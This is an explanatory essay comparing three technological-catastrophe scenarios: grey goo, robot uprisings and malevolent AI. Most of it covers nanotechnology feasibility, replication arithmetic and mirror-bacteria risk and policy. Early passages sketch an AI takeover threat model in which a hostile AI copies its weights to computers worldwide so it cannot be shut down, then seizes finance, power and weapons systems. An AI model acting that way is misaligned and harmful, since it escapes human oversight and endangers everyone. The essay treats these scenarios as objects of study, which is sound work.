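# Grey goo, robot uprisings and malevolent AI: three scenarios of technological catastrophe compared

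## What are the three scenarios, and where did they come from?

Grey goo, the robot uprising and the malevolent AI are three hypothetical ways in which human-made technology could end civilisation or take control of it from humans. The danger in grey goo is a microscopic machine that multiplies, in a robot uprising it is a large number of strong or armed machines, and in the third case it is software. None of these has happened. The three rest on different sciences and go back to different writers, though people often discuss them together as versions of one danger. Those writers' worries were not always the ones shown in films.

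The grey goo scenario starts with a machine smaller than a bacterium that makes copies of itself from the materials around it. Anything that copies itself, whether a bacterium, a machine or a program, is a replicator. The machine gets loose, or somebody releases it, and it feeds on living matter. Its copies copy themselves too, and before long they have turned plants, animals and people into a mass of tiny machines. The machines do this simply by feeding and multiplying, without any plan or hostility.

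In a robot uprising, people come to depend on large numbers of robots for factory work, transport, housework and war. Many of the robots then act together against the people they serve, because of a fault, a hostile command or some purpose of their own, and win by force.

In the third scenario, a developer trains an AI system that turns out to be very capable and hostile. It copies itself to computers around the world, so that nobody can switch it off, and then seizes the systems people depend on, such as money, communications, power and weapons. To copy itself, it must copy its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. Sir John Dermot Turing, nephew of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, gave a short popular version of this scenario in Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial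 intelligence*. In his version, a system that can spread itself around the world has "escaped in the instant that it is invented" and cannot be unplugged.

Several terms for this last scenario are easy to confuse. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive power over the world. A rogue AI operates outside anyone's control. A malevolent AI seeks to do harm for its own sake, whereas a misaligned AI has goals other than those its makers or users intended and might do harm in pursuing them, without any ill will.

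### From von Neumann to grey goo

The theory behind grey goo is older than nanotechnology. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, but a factory is more complicated than its products, which suggested that a line of machines building machines would get simpler with each generation. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he sought a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could reproduce without outside control and perhaps become more complex.

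His answer has two main parts, a constructor that can build whatever a coded description specifies, and the description itself. The constructor follows the description to build the new machine, then a copying device duplicates the description and puts the duplicate inside, so that the new machine can repeat the process. Without the copying step, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, without end. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, date von Neumann's first paper on the subject to a symposium in Pasadena in September 1948. He died in 1957 with most of the work unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed many of the manuscripts (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

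Von Neumann considered the repeating pattern of a growing crystal a trivial kind of self-reproduction. In *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of a history of self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin quote his requirement that a true self-reproducer also have "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations". Grey goo would not need this ability, because a machine that only made exact copies of itself would be bad enough.

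In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler applied the idea at the scale of molecules. He credited von Neumann with the principles and pointed to the living cell as proof that molecular machinery can replicate. He then proposed the molecular assembler, a nanoscale machine that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Most of the uses he wanted for it were benign, and one long passage describes a rocket engine growing in a vat in less than a day. But he also imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Enthusiasts already called this "grey goo", though Drexler explained that the replicators need be neither grey nor gooey. Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, prefers the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems.

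Novelists took up grey goo, among them Michael Crichton, whose *Prey* (2002) has swarms of tiny flying robots. University of Toronto Magazine remarks that many people think it unfair to associate grey goo with nanotechnology. Drexler also came to dislike the scenario, calling it "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*. Whether anyone could build assemblers at all remains in dispute.

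### Drexler's bottle

Replicators are alarming because of the arithmetic, which Drexler's own example still explains most clearly. He first estimated how long a replicator would take to copy itself. He put its parts (several assembler arms, a reader for the instruction tape, chemical processors and a simple computer) at fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. He also assumed that it could handle a million atoms per second, close to the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. At that speed, one copy takes 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, which is about what a bacterium needs under good conditions. The assembler itself is hypothetical, an extrapolation from real enzymes and bacteria.

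Now put one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. If it made copies that did nothing further, there would be thirty-six of them after ten hours, and after a century enough to form what Drexler called "a respectable speck". But each copy also copies. One becomes two after 1,000 seconds, then four, then eight. The time a population of replicators needs to double is its doubling time, and if that time is *T*, a single replicator has become

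N = 2^(t/T)

after a time *t*. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which makes 36 doublings, and 2^36 is 68,719,476,736. Hence Drexler's figure of over 68 billion.

He added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. His figures are correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so a tonne contains about 5 × 10^19 replicators. Reaching that number takes 66 doublings, or a little over eighteen hours. Reaching the mass of the Earth takes 138 doublings, or about thirty-eight hours.

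Growth of this kind gives little warning. Each doubling adds as many replicators as already exist, so a bottle that is half empty will be empty in 1,000 seconds. With a doubling time ten times as long, the growth follows the same pattern, and the population reaches 68 billion in 100 hours, a little over four days.

Drexler did not expect the replicators to reach the mass of the Earth. He wrote that the bottle holding their feedstock (the raw material for copies) would run dry "long before" then. Bacteria double about as fast, and they have not outweighed the planet in billions of years because they also run out of feedstock. The formula assumes unlimited food, energy and room. How far a real replicator would get depends on how much of each it could find, which the formula leaves out.

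### Butler's successors and Čapek's robots

The idea of machines as a rival species appeared in print within four years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, had read the book soon after arriving. On 13 June 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

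The letter is a strangely peaceful ancestor of the robot revolt. Butler's machines have no evil passions, jealousy or avarice. They treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, mend them and produce their young. They gain supremacy without seizing it, as more and more people spend their lives tending machines. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately. He wrote that if anybody replied that this was impossible, that only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

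It is hard to say how seriously he meant it. Taylor and Dorin, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, note that commentators disagree even on whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticising it. Two years later he published a second letter that treated machines as extensions of the human body. He returned to the darker version in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he argued that no single machine needs to copy itself as long as machines collectively produce machines. In 1879, the narrator of one of George Eliot's last essays foresaw machines with "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" that would no longer need their keepers.

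The violence in the robot scenario came from a play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920. In it, artificial workers revolt and kill every human being but one. The play opened in Prague in 1921 and reached New York the next year, and its success spread the word "robot" around the world. Čapek's robots are made of synthetic living matter, not metal, and he was a little annoyed by the attention they got. "I was much more interested in men than in Robots", he replied to his London critics, according to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R.*

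### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Mathematicians also took up Butler's idea. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that at some stage we should expect machines to take control in the way *Erewhon* describes. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, added a mechanism, missing from Butler, by which machines could overtake people quickly. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) observed that a good enough machine could design an even better one, leading to an "explosion". He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

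The better-known version dates from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be better at it than people, its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who has written a book on AI risk, points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations usually leave out that condition.

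Good's reasoning is neat, but it proves less than people sometimes suppose. It gives no rate comparable to Drexler's 1,000 seconds. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be slow and eventually level off. The machine's hatred and its flight across the world's computers are additions from the popular scenario. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depended on building one early, because he hoped it would solve problems that people could not. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

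### Why Bill Joy put them together

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did the most to join these separate fears. His essay for the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), named three technologies that might make humans an endangered species: robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three involved replication, which Joy contrasted with conventional weapons by writing that "A bomb is blown up only once", but one bot can become many.

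His second reason was that individuals or small groups could use the new technologies to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy had met Drexler's ideas in the 1980s but put them aside after physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist friend told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it did not happen in that time.

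Much of the press coverage concerned a passage that Joy had quoted, with some reluctant agreement, from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Butler had made essentially the same argument, humorously, in 1863. The Register (2000) considered Joy's essay a landmark and complained that sensationalists had seized on the extract.

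Joy's list differs slightly from the popular one. It includes engineered organisms, and it has no separate entry for AI because he assumed that a dangerous intelligence would live in a robot body and build more robots. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for much of his career, also considered software that copies itself, but he set it aside as a nuisance that at worst "disables a machine or takes down a network". That was a reasonable view of the computer worms of 2000, but it looks much less safe once a self-copying program can plan and power grids and banks depend on the networks.

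Replication alone is also a poor test of danger, so a comparison of the three scenarios has to cover more than copying. A government could order a million military robots from ordinary factories, and none of them would need to copy itself. Good's machine becomes dangerous by improving rather than multiplying.

### Five questions to ask of each

- What can the machine do? This takes in physical abilities, such as digesting wood or lifting a person, and mental ones, such as planning or breaking into a computer. It matters a good deal whether a scenario needs abilities that exist, abilities that engineers can see how to reach, or abilities that nobody knows how to build.
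- Can it multiply? If so, what do the copies consist of, and what is the doubling time? For an AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, the relevant feat is autonomous replication: setting up working copies of an AI model on other computers without human help.
- What drives it? The possibilities run from nothing at all, through the orders of a human user, to goals of the machine's own.
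- How does it escape control? Every version of these stories has a moment at which people would like to stop the machine and cannot. Popular accounts tend to hurry past it. An accident, a saboteur, a deliberate release and an escape by the machine itself are different events, and they call for different precautions.
- Can it last without people? Self-sufficiency is the ability of machines to power, repair and replace themselves without human labour. Butler's machines lacked it, which is why he expected them to be kind. Eliot's had it.

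### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

People who argue over which scenario is worst often have different outcomes in mind. A global catastrophe does enormous harm across the world, perhaps killing hundreds of millions of people, but leaves survivors who can rebuild, while extinction leaves none. After a permanent loss of control, people may go on living, possibly in comfort, but they can never again decide their own future. Butler's letter ends with humanity in this state, well fed and domesticated. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* groups human extinction with any other "unrecoverable global catastrophe". The usual term for the whole group is existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

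Under that definition, a catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent. Grey goo that stripped one continent and then ran out of food would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. An AI takeover that people reversed after five years would not be existential either, however many died. Whether comfortable captivity counts as a drastic loss is partly a question of values. Butler claimed, perhaps seriously, that people would be better off.

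The distinction also affects how probabilities can be compared. Extinction by grey goo is one kind of catastrophe by grey goo, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Loss of control does not nest in this way, since it could happen without a single death. Estimates of the chance of AI takeover therefore cannot be compared directly with estimates of the chance that nanomachines kill everyone. Joy saw part of this problem in 2000, when he quoted two estimates of humanity's chances of survival and added that they left out the "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction".

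## Could grey goo be built, by accident or on purpose?

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and a grey goo replicator would have to do much more than an assembler does. The replicator in Drexler's example sat in a bottle of prepared chemicals and only had to copy itself. Outdoors, it would also have to find food and protect itself. *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the field's risks, as listing five capabilities that grey goo would need in one small package: mobility, a shell, control, metabolism and fabrication. Bacteria have all five, but an engineer would have to design each one and fit them together in something about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

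### What the machine would have to do

The replicator in the bottle takes in a few kinds of molecule, all known in advance. A forest contains wood, leaves, insects and soil, whose molecules differ in shape and in the bonds that hold them together. Living things break such molecules down with enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, and an enzyme that cuts cellulose does not break down fat. An omnivorous machine would need many different tools, or one crude method, such as heat, that breaks everything. It would have to build each extra tool every time it copied itself, so a wide diet would slow its reproduction. The machine would also have to reach its food. It could drift on wind or water, as spores do, but then it could not choose where it landed.

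A replicator needs energy as well as atoms. Sugar and fat release energy when they react with oxygen, so a replicator on the forest floor could in principle burn part of what it consumed. But waterlogged mud contains little oxygen, and sunlight reaches only the surface of a growing heap of replicators.

The machine also needs room for the coded description that von Neumann's scheme requires. The Center expected the blueprints and the computers that interpret them to take up significant space, even at this scale.

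Fabrication is probably the hardest requirement, because the machine has to make every one of its own parts, including the tools that make them. A car factory can buy its bearings and computer chips, but a replicator that makes 99 per cent of its parts has to find the other 1 per cent in its surroundings.

Mistakes also limit what it can build. Suppose that a machine consists of *N* atoms, that it places them one at a time, that each placement goes wrong with probability *p*, and that a single misplaced atom ruins the copy. The chance of a working copy is then

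(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

For the billion atoms that Drexler assumed, an error rate of one in a billion gives a working copy 37 per cent of the time. At one error in a hundred million, only about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. If each attempt takes 1,000 seconds, each working copy takes more than eight months. A real design would tolerate some faults. Cells make far more mistakes in their proteins and survive, because they check some of what they make and keep spares of most molecules. But checking and spares need extra parts, which the machine must also build.

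Finally, the machine has to last. It must replace whatever wears out, and its shell must keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light while letting food in and waste out. Bacteria do all this, so it breaks no law of physics. There was a well-known quarrel over whether anyone could do it with mechanical parts.

### Smalley's fingers

Drexler's opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asked how soon we would see Drexler's nanoscale robots and answered "never".

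In a passage that Finney (2001) excerpted for a mailing list, Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on the exact position and identity of all the nearby atoms, including those it does not join. To put one atom in the right place, a robot would therefore have to control the neighbouring atoms too, which Smalley supposed would take an extra arm for each. Because the arms must themselves be made of atoms, they would not all fit in the reaction space, which is only about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom would also bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often could not release it in the right spot. He considered both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

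Drexler answered with an open letter in the spring of 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. His assemblers would hold reactive molecules in position and let them react, which enzymes and ribosomes already do without such fingers. Ribosomes build proteins in every living cell by joining amino acids in the order the genes specify. They do this without a finger for each atom, so precise construction cannot depend on having such fingers.

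In his reply, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. He argued that an assembler using enzymes would need water, a supply of fresh enzymes, and a way to select the right one and detect damage to it. It also could not make anything that is unstable in water, and Smalley pointed out that biology makes no steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that he said had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

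Drexler replied that he had mentioned enzymes only as an example of chemistry without fingers, and that his system would contain none. He had in mind a very small factory, with computers to control it and conveyors to carry the parts. In an ordinary solution, molecules meet at random, and the chemist relies on differences in reactivity to get the right product. Drexler's machinery would bring two molecules together at chosen points and keep everything else away, which would prevent most side reactions. He expected it to perform millions of these steps a second, with about the reliability of computer switching. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or make something else.

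In the last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The reacting atoms all move, and they must follow one particular path among a great many, while the arm controls only a few directions of movement. An enzyme guides them with a large, intricate arrangement of other atoms. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that an arm could reliably carry out more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having scared children.

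Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley's objection would also rule out ribosomes if it applied to everything that builds molecules precisely. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, read Smalley's reply as agreement that assemblers could do precise chemistry with enzyme-like tools. Smalley did agree to that, but only for chemistry in water, which he thought useless for most of what Drexler wanted to make. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents that contain hardly any.

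The length of Smalley's list is still unresolved. A replicator needs a reliable reaction for every kind of bond in its own body, so showing that one or even ten reactions work does not settle the question. Drexler relied on the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* and had no working assembler. Smalley inferred from the lack of a working strategy that Drexler implicitly agreed with him, but that does not follow.

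The disagreement about water also matters less for grey goo than it did for the two men. Smalley asked how a nanobot could make a laser or a radio. A replicator that only eats and multiplies needs neither, so it could consist entirely of wet, protein-like parts, and nothing in Smalley's letters rules that out. He said only that a water-based replicator would have many vulnerabilities and limitations, but bacteria have them too and have still spread almost everywhere.

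### Why a factory would do instead of a swarm

Free-roaming replicators had seemed necessary because a single assembler is very slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a machine that places a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to put them together. Making anything of useful size therefore takes an enormous number of assemblers working at once, and the obvious way to produce that many was to have them copy themselves.

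In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the Center's research director, argued that a whole factory could copy itself. Phoenix had already worked out an example in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003). Many small fabricators each make a tiny piece, and other machinery joins the pieces into larger and larger blocks until the product is big enough to use. Such a nanofactory can make a second, the two can make two more, and output keeps doubling as it did in Drexler's bottle.

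Unlike grey goo, a nanofactory cannot gather its own raw materials. Somebody has to supply them in purified form, and growth stops when the supply stops. The paper's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), compared the factory's mobility to a desktop printer's, and a robot arm removed from it to a light bulb removed from its socket. A nanofactory is also more sensible to build. It needs no weatherproof shell, digestive system or means of travel, so more of its machinery can go into making things.

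A nanofactory is very unlikely to become grey goo by accident. It would have to be able to move about, digest unprocessed material and survive outdoors, and its designers would have no reason to give it any of these abilities. It is also unlikely to evolve them. Bacteria can evolve because many small changes to their genes leave them in working order, and the survivors pass the changes on. Phoenix and Drexler noted that a manufacturing system need not be able to change in this way.

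The Center went further and said that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident". That seems too strong. Suppose a company built foraging replicators to digest oil spills and limited them to twenty generations. These machines would already have most of what grey goo requires, and if the limit failed, the result would be an accident in the ordinary sense. Still, such an accident could happen only after somebody had decided to make machines that forage.

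Neither Phoenix nor Drexler denied that someone might build grey goo on purpose. In the press release, Phoenix said that runaway replication could come only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". The Center thought that grey goo had essentially no military or commercial value and little value to terrorists, though a blackmailer might use it. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because people write computer viruses just for the challenge. Freitas accepted that free replicators might be inefficient and unnecessary but replied that somebody might build them anyway. He wanted a ban on that kind of machine alone.

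Phoenix was more concerned that nanofactories could produce ordinary, non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities. He was probably right that governments would have more reason to build those, since grey goo cannot be aimed. But nanofactories would also make grey goo easier to build. Someone with a nanofactory would not have to invent molecular manufacturing first, and would already have the fabrication and much of the control that grey goo requires, though they would still have to add the rest.

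### What chemists can build

In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms, dragging each one into position with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope on a surface cooled nearly to absolute zero. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so this did little to answer Smalley's objection. Ten years later, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University addressed it more directly. They used the tip of the same kind of microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule, move it to a chosen iron atom and make the two bond. A mechanical arm had carried out a precise reaction and let go of the product, but the equipment was far larger than the product and could not make any part of itself.

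Other chemists make molecules with moving parts. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made one of the machines most like an assembler, a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular track, picks up the amino acids in its way and joins them in order. It took about twelve hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome can add fifteen or twenty in a second. It also used up its track, so each machine worked only once.

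Work on artificial cells gives a better idea of how far off a self-copying machine is. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of a September 2025 workshop in Washington, reports that speakers described both a synthetic ribosome and an artificial cell as significant technical challenges. Researchers attempting either one can study a working original and build with its usual materials, whereas the designer of a mechanical replicator would have no original to copy.

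### Mirror bacteria

The artificial replicator that most worries biologists today is biological, a hypothetical cell called a mirror bacterium. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Life overwhelmingly uses one form of each. DNA and RNA have right-handed building blocks, and proteins have left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

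On its own, a mirror-image bacterium would work exactly as well as the ordinary one it copied, provided that its food was also mirror-image or was achiral (without handedness). Evolution could never produce one, because it proceeds by small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. A laboratory might, and its designers could use mirror-image versions of the molecules that ordinary bacteria use to digest food, repair themselves and store instructions, rather than inventing new ones.

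The danger of a mirror cell comes from how poorly its molecules would fit with those of other organisms. In Think Global Health, some of the scientists who have warned about mirror bacteria compare the mismatch to a left hand in a right-handed glove. A phage, a virus that preys on bacteria, must attach to molecules on a cell's surface and then get the cell to copy its genes, and a mirror cell has the wrong molecules for both. Amoebae and other predators might be unable to digest mirror bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not affect them.

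The same problem could disable immune systems. Immune cells recognise bacteria through molecules that fit together. They also cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably prompted antibodies. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in the tissues without special adaptation to their host, and so might infect an unusually wide range of species. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, Stanford microbiologist David Relman compared this to everyone having profound immune deficiencies towards one form of life.

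These fears became widely known in December 2024, when *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science*, accompanied by a long technical report. Its 38 authors came from ten countries, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical of the danger at first, but the group concluded that it could not rule out a mirror bacterium that invaded many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

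They did not think that laboratories could contain the risk. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and another group could later make a version without it. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Since the benefits looked small and mostly obtainable by other means, they recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms were safe. They wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

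A mirror bacterium would do its damage by infecting other organisms, whereas grey goo would turn a forest into copies of itself. The bacterium could not do that, because most of the food in a forest would have the wrong handedness for it. It would live on the simpler nutrients that have no handedness.

### How strong is the case against them?

The evidence on immunity comes from separate molecules, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test and making one would create the danger being studied. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, notes that immune systems might recognise more of a mirror bacterium than experiments on proteins suggest. They also rely on glycans, chains of sugar molecules that help them tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and the handedness of glycans already varies between species. Early computer simulations do support the fear that few existing antibiotics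 would work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that immune detection should not be hard to check in a laboratory, and the centre has drawn up experiments that would not bring mirror life any closer.

Ecology is the other large uncertainty. A mirror bacterium would compete with ordinary bacteria that can eat the same achiral food and much more. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this handicap but think that freedom from predators might outweigh it in some places. A population spreads if it reproduces faster than it dies, and most established bacterial populations are roughly in balance. Nobody has real figures for mirror bacteria, but as an invented example, a strain that died at a quarter of the usual rate would spread if it reproduced at half the usual rate and die out if it reproduced at a fifth. Speakers at the National Academies workshop differed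 on whether mirror cells could survive in nature, and one said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

Some scientists think the alarm goes further than this evidence supports. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that divergent views urgently needed to be bridged. According to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, considers the risks exaggerated, while the biochemist Sven Klussmann thinks they are worth considering but warns against restricting research too early. *Mirror Life* presents Alexander Titus's argument that this is a familiar cycle, in which people imagined disasters from recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops and called for bans, but the technologies brought benefits and the disasters never happened.

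That record is a good reason to demand evidence, but a weaker reason to feel reassured. Scientists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s could start with small experiments under strict rules and relax the rules as results came in. If a self-sustaining mirror bacterium escaped, researchers might not get a second attempt. The objections to the warning also mostly concern how likely the worst outcome is, and do little to show that creating a mirror bacterium would be worth even a small chance of it.

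Estimates of when mirror life could be created are fairly consistent. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create it was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) reported a similar estimate, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also estimated ten years or more but added that focus, resources and innovation could shorten that. Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

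### What scientists and governments have done

Until recently, governments funded this research. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", and Chinese and European funders supported related work. According to Ireland, researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and the scientists behind the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to make them. Signatories to a statement at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

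By February 2026 there was still no moratorium. Fady was disappointed, because he thought a rule against research leading directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial. It is much harder to say where earlier research should stop, and the sharpest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins for drugs far easier to produce but would bring a mirror cell closer. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Other participants thought significant technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror organism. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell.

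In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger, because they expect few reliable early warnings and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work openly with China, since secrecy could start a race that both countries need to avoid.

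In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. Early detection could give people time to protect themselves locally, but Adamala and colleagues doubted that any countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria once they had spread through the wild.

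## How fast could self-replicating machines consume the living world?

Drexler wrote in 1986 that replicators might reduce the biosphere to dust in days, but he did not show how he reached that figure. Soon after Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked through the problem in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He examined how quickly a hypothetical replicator that could live on any organic matter could turn the whole biosphere into copies of itself, a process he called ecophagy. He concluded that every scenario he examined would leave time to detect the machines and stop them. According to Edge, an online magazine, the paper reached the officials responsible for President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative.

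That May, members of the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, argued over it for several days. The chief critic was the programmer Hal Finney, who welcomed hard numbers in a debate that had relied on generalities but did not think they supported the conclusion (Finney 2000, *Freitas on Gray Goo*).

### Two hours, with nothing in the way

Drexler calculated the growth of replicators up to the mass of the Earth, but rock would supply them with little energy or carbon. Freitas calculated that natural radioactivity in rock yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts. Rock also contains roughly a thousand times less carbon than living things do. Freitas therefore assumed that replicators would consume living matter, which supplies both carbon and fuel. He estimated that it weighs about 5 × 10^15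 kilograms in all, including 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon. Replicators made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms.

At the other end he put a single replicator of 70 million atoms, weighing 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms. At a million atoms a second it would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. (Drexler had allowed a billion atoms, and so 1,000 seconds.) If nothing slows the growth, the time to convert everything is

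t = τ × ln(final mass / initial mass)

where τ is the time a machine takes to build its own mass and ln is the natural logarithm. The final mass is about 7 × 10^32 times the initial mass, and the logarithm of that is about 76. The answer is 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. If τ were one second it would be 76 seconds, but Freitas thought that probably unachievable, because arms moving that fast would overheat and make mistakes.

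The formula assumes that each part of a half-built copy starts work as soon as that part is finished. If a copy has to be complete before it can start, the same growth takes 109 doublings, which is three hours at 100 seconds each or thirty hours at Drexler's 1,000. The amount of living matter hardly affects any of these figures, because twice as much would take only one more doubling to consume.

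### Distance and scarce elements

Replicators cannot eat a forest they have not reached. If they travel at speed *v* from *N* evenly spaced release sites, and the Earth's radius is *R*, Freitas put the minimum time to cover the planet at roughly

t = √(4πR² / N) / v

He took *v* as 10 metres a second, about the average speed of the wind. The formula gives 26 days for a release from one site, which he rounded to 30. It gives six hours for 10,000 sites and forty minutes for a million. Distance would therefore slow an accident, which starts in one place, far more than an attack by somebody who could use a fleet of aircraft to release the machines at many sites.

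Crowding would slow the accident further. Michael Lorrey, responding to Finney, pointed out that only the replicators on the edge of a colony can reach fresh material, while those in the middle must run out, shut down or consume their neighbours. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of machines packed on a flat surface like the cells of a honeycomb. Exponential growth ends after about five generations, once neighbours have closed off each machine's sides. After that the colony spreads outward, and its area grows with the square of the time. An edge that advanced at one metre a second, a slow walk, would take about 230 days to reach the far side of the world.

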